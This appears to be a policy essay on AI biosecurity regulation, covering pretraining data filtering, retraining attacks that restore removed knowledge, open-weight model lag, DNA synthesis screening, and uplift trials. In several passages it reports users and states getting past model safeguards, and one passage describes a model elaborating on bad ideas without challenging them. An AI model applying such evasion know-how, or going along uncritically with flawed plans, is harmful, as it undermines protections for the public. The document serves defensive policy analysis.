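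The filtered models scored much lower on a public multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of biological text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who could afford this much training could probably afford more. They thought good training material would be harder to get, since the harmless research dataset and tests they used as a stand-in had cost over $200,000 to make.

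Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Adding a second type of safeguard helped with this, but none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied information. The models were also small, far from the frontier, and not trained to hold conversations or carry out long tasks.

Later work addressed some of these doubts. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training text and also repeatedly pushed the model away from the unwanted subject during training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. To restore the lost ability in a billion-parameter model, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as if the training text had only been filtered.

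In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford studied whether filtering works in larger models. They removed individual words and fragments instead of whole documents. According to a later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion for each token.

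The same paper describes how developers of specialized biology models already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the model's dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Nobody can say how much the filter had helped, because there was no unfiltered version to compare it with.

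Filtering suits open models better than any other safeguard, because the developer finishes the work before release and has nothing to monitor afterward. A law could reasonably require it for a narrow set of biological subjects. Filtering is less likely to help against cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that it works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

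### What the lag behind closed models means for a national law

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the abilities tested.

| Who measured it, and when | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
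| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The CAISI figures come from the release dates of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's newer estimate, which uses GLM-5.3, leaves that conclusion uncertain. AISI also cautioned that its result did not show whether open models would soon repeat the jumps that closed models made in April. A lag of about half a year is a reasonable estimate for hacking. None of these tests measures the lag in biology.

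The leading open-weight models in these comparisons were Chinese. A US law that barred American companies from publishing weaker open models would therefore do little to stop attackers, who could download the Chinese ones. It would hurt American researchers and start-ups, some of whom already depend on Chinese models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing them would be a "big problem for doing research". On this point the open-source developers had the better argument. A restriction would matter much more if an American company were about to publish a model stronger than any Chinese release.

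Rules for closed American models would still gain some time. Suppose they kept a dangerous ability entirely out of attackers' hands until a Chinese open-weight model with the same ability appeared four to seven months later. If attacks were equally likely in every month, the rules would prevent between 17% and 29% of the harm from that ability over two years. The higher estimate of danger given earlier was based on the assumption that an early rule would prevent 25%, which is close to the most a purely national law could achieve. The share would be larger if new dangers kept appearing, because the law would delay each one.

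AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Half a year is enough to fix a great deal of software if the people responsible act quickly, but too short to develop and stockpile vaccines.

Governments can also try to lengthen the lag. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. He believed distillation was bringing Chinese companies within a few months of the frontier. The open letter, dated three days before his post, had defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique and asked governments to use targeted measures against unlawful copying. Amodei also favored such measures. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation could slow Chinese developers, but they would not make the models those developers eventually publish any safer.

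### Equal tests, delayed release and exemptions

Anthropic has tried to take a middle position. In October 2024, it wrote that regulation should neither favor nor disfavor open weights unless uniform tests showed them to be more or less dangerous. In July 2026, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and said he had never supported a ban on open weights. He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

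This did not reassure critics. Masnick (2026) wrote in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good." David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture.

The disagreement is partly about how to test open and closed models equally. A regulator could test a closed model with its filters and account monitoring in place, because an attacker would face them too. An attacker can remove an open model's safeguards, so Tse and colleagues recommend testing it for the worst that a well-resourced group could make it do after further training. Two equally capable models could then get different results. That is fair if the aim is to hold both to the same level of risk, but a legislature should admit that this approach would prohibit open release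 of the most dangerous models.

The letter's signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted models tested before release. Testing first is safer when nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release.

Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and he thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. There is some evidence for this. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses set danger lines, and Z.ai's involvement shows that a leading Chinese developer is willing to endorse the principle. The Chinese government has been less clear. In July, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and AI that stays secure and controllable, but China had not yet decided how to balance them (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In the United States,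 the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly did not cover open models.

Delayed release is a milder option, and Z.ai has already tried it. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 while it finished its safety work. Tse and colleagues describe a release first to vetted security partners, then to customers using the model on hosted servers, and finally to everyone. By mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, so the delay probably lasted at most about ten weeks.

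Delaying the public release of a model's weights by a few weeks gives defenders a chance to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. It also lets the developer cancel the release if tests go badly. But a developer that delays voluntarily loses customers if a rival publishes first, which is a reason to require the same wait from everyone. For biological risks, a few extra weeks would make little difference unless the tests led the developer to keep the weights private.

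Exempting less capable models has the widest support. Amodei wanted to exempt most start-ups and universities from mandatory testing, which would answer much of the objection about research and cost. The threshold for exemption is hard to set. Tse and colleagues propose the lightest treatment for models well below the closed frontier and the strictest for models that surpass it. That could fail when the frontier is moving quickly, because a model far behind the best closed one might still be dangerous, and attackers could use it without the closed model's safeguards. A fixed threshold of dangerous ability would be safer. Regulators would need to measure a model's ability after the kind of further training an attacker might use, and developers would need to repeat the test whenever they substantially changed the model.

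## The case for controlling materials and strengthening defences instead of regulating models

An attacker with a capable open-weight model still has to obtain biological materials and equipment and do skilled laboratory work. Some researchers who accept that people could misuse AI therefore want governments to focus on these later steps, where a rule works equally well whichever model the attacker used.

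Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this position in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which societies will take decades to absorb. Their argument about misuse does not depend on that forecast. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for slow-moving organizations to adopt a tool. In their view, the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand an attack. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, rejects their premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, arguing that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve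 their weapons.

### What a model can know about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which a model often lacks. Their main example is phishing. A criminal looks up an employee's public posts, asks a model for a persuasive email, and later uses the password the employee gives away. The model receives only the request for an email, which a marketing department could just as well have sent. A model strict enough to refuse it would also refuse honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training do more good because they work at the point of attack. For biological weapons, they think the equivalent point is where people acquire and order materials.

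They accept that refusal training deters casual attackers, and their argument is strongest where every step looks ordinary. It is weaker for biology, where relatively few people have a good reason to ask some of the most worrying questions. But even there, the wording of a request may not reveal much. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two of them involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Anthropic wrote that intent is hard to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives.

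The company concluded that it needs information about accounts and institutions to check whether a user is legitimate, which partly concedes the point about context. Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving models extensive personal information because that creates new security risks. But a company could avoid most of those risks by verifying a customer's employer once, before granting access to sensitive biology. This works only while the model stays on the company's servers.

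### Regulation by use

Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer governments to regulate how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. Many dangerous uses already have a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices whether or not they contain AI, and aviation authorities have held AI to their existing safety standards. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. In each case the regulator knows the setting, can hold an identifiable company responsible, and doesn't burden harmless uses of the same technology.

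Anthropic replies that one general product serves every use. The same chatbot edits a cover letter, fixes a program and answers a question about viruses, so its developer cannot sort customers by purpose in advance. This is a good reply when applied to catastrophic misuse, for the same reason that Newsom's point about use was weak. But making a biological weapon is already a crime, and governments can regulate the businesses that supply the materials. In biology, then, regulation by use mostly means controlling materials.

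Narayanan and Kapoor also object to model restrictions on liberty grounds. They think three features each increase the justification a government intervention needs: responding to anticipated harm, burdening people who did not cause the harm, and bypassing the normal legislative process. SB 1047 had the first two but not the third, since a legislature passed it. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example is a fair warning about how governments treat dual-use software, though the harm officials feared from encryption was much smaller than a pandemic.

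### How suppliers screen synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by the mid-2000s private groups had developed screening software that suppliers could adopt voluntarily.

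Screening has two parts. The supplier compares the order with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. A match does not prove bad intent, because a vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus, so someone has to review the order and the customer together. Most databases list known threats. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls for screeners to also predict what a sequence does. This matters more now that researchers have used AI to design new viruses.

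Many leading American companies already meet the standards that a proposed federal law would impose (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026), but others do not. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily, which a badly designed rule could prevent.

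### Where screening is compulsory

At the end of 2025, the United States had no general law requiring nucleic acid synthesis screening. A framework issued in April 2024 told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

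The new policy is considerably stricter than the 2024 framework, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards for the organizations that screen orders and test whether they meet them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers must send orders to one of these verified screeners, check customers' identities, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

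The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

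The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals do not have to use approved suppliers. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, a supplier serving only private customers also has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could withdraw the policy, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. The government encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back older machines but does not require it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, still welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, and hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer.

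Congress could make gene synthesis screening compulsory. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would cover every supplier selling to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House has its own bipartisan bill. If neither passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

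Europe has also relied on voluntary screening. In October 2024, Britain published non-binding guidance for suppliers and customers. ARI (2026) reported in January that the European Commission had put screening into a biotechnology bill, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve such a bill before it becomes law. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules may spread faster through trade than through diplomacy, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers.

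AI companies support this form of regulation more readily than rules on their own models. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The cost of screening would fall on companies that make synthetic DNA, but leaders of American companies in that industry signed too, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as an attempt to shift the blame.

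### Surveillance, reserves and protective equipment

Screening can fail, and it does nothing about natural outbreaks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore propose a national monitoring system that would test wastewater and use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can therefore find pathogens nobody was looking for. A law would set targets for coverage and speed of detection. A dedicated fund would pay for the system over several years and release extra money automatically in an emergency.

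Early warning saves lives only if people can act on it. The Belfer Center group therefore proposes a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and manufacturing capacity, modeled on the arrangement under which American airlines make aircraft available to the military in a crisis. The group also wants hospitals to keep clinical trial teams ready. It wants the government to invest in prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses and in the capacity to supply tests, treatments and protective equipment quickly. Good respirators are especially useful at the start, because they filter an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it, while vaccines and most treatments take longer to become available.

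These measures may also discourage attacks. A government considering a biological weapon has less to gain if it expects its target to detect the outbreak quickly, contain it and trace its source. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI-enabled bioweapons, treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Deterrence is less likely to work on someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not care about being caught, though faster detection and better equipment would still reduce deaths.

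Preparedness has a clear advantage over rules for models because it is useful even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon. Someone who accepts the lower estimate of danger given earlier would reject a $10 billion rule on AI, but could still want wastewater testing and respirators for the next natural pandemic. However, defenders start at a disadvantage because pathogens copy themselves, while Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe defense as diffuse, expensive and reactive.

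### Open models, states and speed

Controls on materials work better than model regulation against the misuse of open-weight models. A supplier can check an order in the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Rules on closed models provide a few months at most before an open model catches up, and Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to strengthen defences. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open models and perhaps access to hosted ones.

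Cyberattacks involve no physical material to control, so the same approach relies on strengthening defences. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend paying people who report software flaws, helping schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix flaws in their own systems, and giving defenders early access to new models. They point out that automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and that free access to those tools strengthened defences.

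Screening and model safeguards are not very effective against states, because a government can run its own laboratories and train its own models, which makes it less dependent on any supplier. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic said the research efforts it had found were linked to states "who routinely evade our access controls". Detection, attribution and medical countermeasures are more useful against states because they do not depend on stopping the attacker in advance. Screening and model safeguards should work better against lone attackers and small groups, who have fewer alternatives and less expertise.

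Controls on materials have not been quicker to introduce than regulation of models. The new screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after Trump ordered it, while SB 1047 would have gone from introduction to its first penalties in 23 months. NTI wants a general screening law early in 2027 and binding rules within a year of that, so the rules would arrive in early 2028 at best. Voluntary screening gave some protection throughout, and agencies can buy respirators without waiting for new rules. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government's record on resilience is "underwhelming". Resilience requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies much more easily.

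### Why most specialists want both

Most biosecurity specialists who have published plans would combine safeguards on models with controls on materials. RAND's nine measures would restrict access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attacks. Guerra called for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) combines filters on biological AI tools with better disease surveillance and enforcement of existing controls on materials. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts assumed both kinds of safeguard when they estimated how far the risk could fall.

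A simple calculation shows what a second layer adds. Suppose that screening would stop half of AI-assisted attacks and rules on models would stop a quarter. If the two worked independently, the share of attacks they stopped together would be

1 − (0.5 × 0.75) = 62.5%

Rules on models would then add 12.5 percentage points to the effect of screening, half of what they would achieve without it. On the higher estimate of danger, their benefit would fall from $25 billion to $12.5 billion, still above the assumed cost of $10 billion. On the lower estimate, it would fall from $80 million to $40 million. Good controls on materials therefore weaken the case for strict rules on models but do not necessarily defeat it. The gain from combining the two would be smaller than calculated here if the attackers who got past one were also the most able to get past the other.

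The remaining disagreement is largely about what to do first. Narayanan and Kapoor would start with DNA screening, tracking of dangerous materials and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps. They also support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but oppose licensing and bans on open models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require DNA screening and, at the same time, biosecurity testing of advanced models before release. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also wants the most powerful models reviewed for national security risks. His colleague Gigi Gronvall considers screening necessary but "only one of many" tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, as 王 reports.

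A general screening law is the easiest place to begin, since supporters and opponents of strict AI rules both want it. It will work only if somebody can test the screeners. The first recommendation in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* is to fund NIST. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warned after the November policy that the agency has much to do in little time, without guaranteed funding. CAISI is part of NIST, so a funding shortage could also hinder the testing of AI models.

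## Whether AI makes biological attacks easier

The argument for acting by the end of 2025 relied most on the risk of biological attacks. By 2025, few specialists doubted that the best models could provide a great deal of knowledge about virology, but they disagreed about how much it would help someone do the laboratory work.

Researchers study this with uplift trials, in which people with AI and people with only the internet do the same task. The researchers often switch off the models' safeguards because an attacker might get around them. The results depend heavily on whether the participants have any training and whether they write answers or handle real samples.

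### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, consists of practical questions about laboratory work in virology. In its hardest form, a model has to pick every correct statement on a list and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialties. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% in November 2025, according to Anthropic, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in April 2026.

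Most of the older tests had stopped being useful by then. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models were mostly below expert level on public biology tests in early 2023 but soon approached perfect scores. When models scored below experts, companies could cite the results as a reason not to worry. A high score is harder to interpret, because it shows that a model has the knowledge but not that a beginner could use it.

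In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the team had expert scores.

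The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objected that accuracy had risen only from 5% to 17%, so novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. That is a fair warning about the headline number, but the tests are so hard that virologists also fail most of the questions on the best-known one. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. Safeguards did little to stop participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

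### What happened in the laboratory

In a 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten novices worked on a routine task with bacteria. Those with AI did slightly better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been chance. One model caused a lot of confusion by referring to a red button that the machine didn't have.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

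Each participant worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks, three of them considered core, together modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew what they had to produce but got no instructions for making it. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate was therefore about a fifth lower with AI (a risk ratio of 0.79), but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to 17%.

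The interval is so wide because very few people succeeded. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in the logarithm of this ratio is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The standard error of the log ratio, 0.65, comes almost entirely from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, because only four people succeeded with AI and five without it. Multiplying 0.65 by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of about 3.6 in either direction. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.22 to 2.8, close to what Hong and colleagues calculated with a more exact method. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23, a higher success rate with AI than without.

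The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because far fewer succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but it could easily have missed a doubling.

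The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference met the standard, though one such result could be due to chance when researchers make many comparisons. The team also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An unplanned analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

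The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and participants never had to join the tasks into one project. But they also could not study between sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, which made it harder. Many used the models badly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect but some signs of a small one.

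### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people thought the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If a lack of it stopped the novices, better models might not help them much, because they would still need to practice.

A later review of the records suggests that the models were also at fault. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and the research organization RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They focused on a planning step in one of the core tasks, which people could do entirely on a computer and where AI should have been most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people as getting this step right, but Rodriguez and colleagues checked what participants had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had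 a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% among those with a workable plan, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and nobody has published a trial in which novices used the better advice in a laboratory.

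SecureBio has also argued that lack of practical skill is a weak barrier in general. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) sorted laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner without a teacher can learn the manual techniques in weeks, and can learn to follow a written procedure reliably in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

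The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task experts expected to be hard because it depends on practical skill. But over 90% of both groups failed to finish the core tasks, even with materials and a laboratory provided. Individual techniques seem easier to learn than skeptics assumed, while completing a whole series of them remains hard. The claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills matters most for policy, but outsiders can hardly check it because publishing the proof would be dangerous.

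### Trials with trained biologists

People with a biology degree may be a greater concern than people without one, because they already have many of the basic skills and are more likely to notice bad advice. Researchers were involved in two of the five worrying cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

Early trials found little evidence that AI makes biological attacks easier. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students planned steps in making a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some without. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

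Anthropic has since run a series of trials in which PhD-level biologists write a complete procedure for recreating a difficult virus but do no laboratory work. Graders check each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make it fail.

| Model the biologists used | Announced | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 9.6 |
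| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4.3 |

The trend is clear but rough. The group using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the group using the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had three days instead of four. The groups were also small, with ten people using Opus 4.5 and twelve using Mythos Preview.

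Biologists with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Before the trial, Anthropic had decided to treat either a score ratio above 2 or an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of growing ability. The ratio was 0.03 below its threshold, a difference far too small for a trial of this size to measure. The average number of critical failures was more clearly above 4.5.

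Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical failures would have met the old standard, but by then Anthropic had lowered the threshold to 1.8, explaining that the procedure in question was already known and published. The new standard is defensible, since even the best procedure in the trial contained two errors that would have ruined it. But the company changed its warning threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it, which is a good argument for having someone else set it.

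Anthropic also asked ten biologists to spend up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview planning a catastrophic biological attack. Outside graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model's help. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant it gave specific information that would save an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, which meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The experts complained that it preferred complicated methods to simple ones and tended to elaborate on bad ideas without challenging them.

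Anthropic distinguishes between helping people with basic training make a known weapon and helping expert teams create a new one worse than any past pandemic. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as capable of the first but not the second. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the same conclusion about a closely related model depended mostly on people finding that model's judgment and ideas inadequate. Outsiders cannot easily repeat such tests, so they have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

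Specialized models may matter more than chatbots for designing new pathogens. In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working viruses with complete genomes designed by AI. They used DNA models from the Evo family, and 16 of the nearly 300 designs they tested worked. All 16 infect bacteria, not people. Skilled biologists guided the design and did the laboratory work, so the experiment provides evidence about what experts can do with AI but almost none about what novices can do.

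General models are improving at related tasks. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyze and design genetic sequences in a test that the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 specialists. On average, the model ranked in the top quarter but below the best specialist. Anthropic considers this ability necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological threats.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

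Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, well before it was settled whether AI makes biological attacks easier. Epoch AI quotes the company as calling the step "precautionary and provisional". OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

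The evidence behind these decisions was limited. In Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Still, Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited with such a trial.

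There is still a good reason to act on thin evidence. A researcher at METR who worked on the Active Site trial argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop. The trial also took a team of four more than a year to organize and run, and developers launched four frontier models while it was under way.

Precautions have also hindered legitimate biologists. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still refusing sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that everyone can use Fable with strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply for access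 to Mythos, which is the same underlying model.

### What uplift would do to the risk of an outbreak

The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted the Active Site result poorly. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, came closest, expecting 8% and 16%.

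AI models' test scores rose faster than most specialists expected. Anyone who estimates the danger from these scores alone will probably overestimate how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory.

After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so most forecasters expected slow progress.

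They expected outbreak risk to rise less than laboratory success. Even if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, as the lower estimate of danger given earlier assumes, they expected the risk only to roughly double. That makes sense, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the pathogen, and because the question included accidental laboratory releases, which AI help for novices would affect much less.

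The Active Site trial makes a fivefold effect very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. For those models, the added risk from novices was probably below even the lower estimate. The trial does not show the same for trained biologists or for the models of late 2026.

### The evidence at the deadline and a year later

Legislators who had to decide by the end of 2025 did not have the best evidence. Active Site finished collecting data in August, but Hong and colleagues did not publish their results until February 18, 2026. Before then, the public evidence consisted mainly of rising test scores, a few small trials and the companies' own warnings. It showed that models could provide more information than most experts could recall and that they helped biologists write better plans, but not that AI enabled anyone to make a pathogen they could not have made without it.

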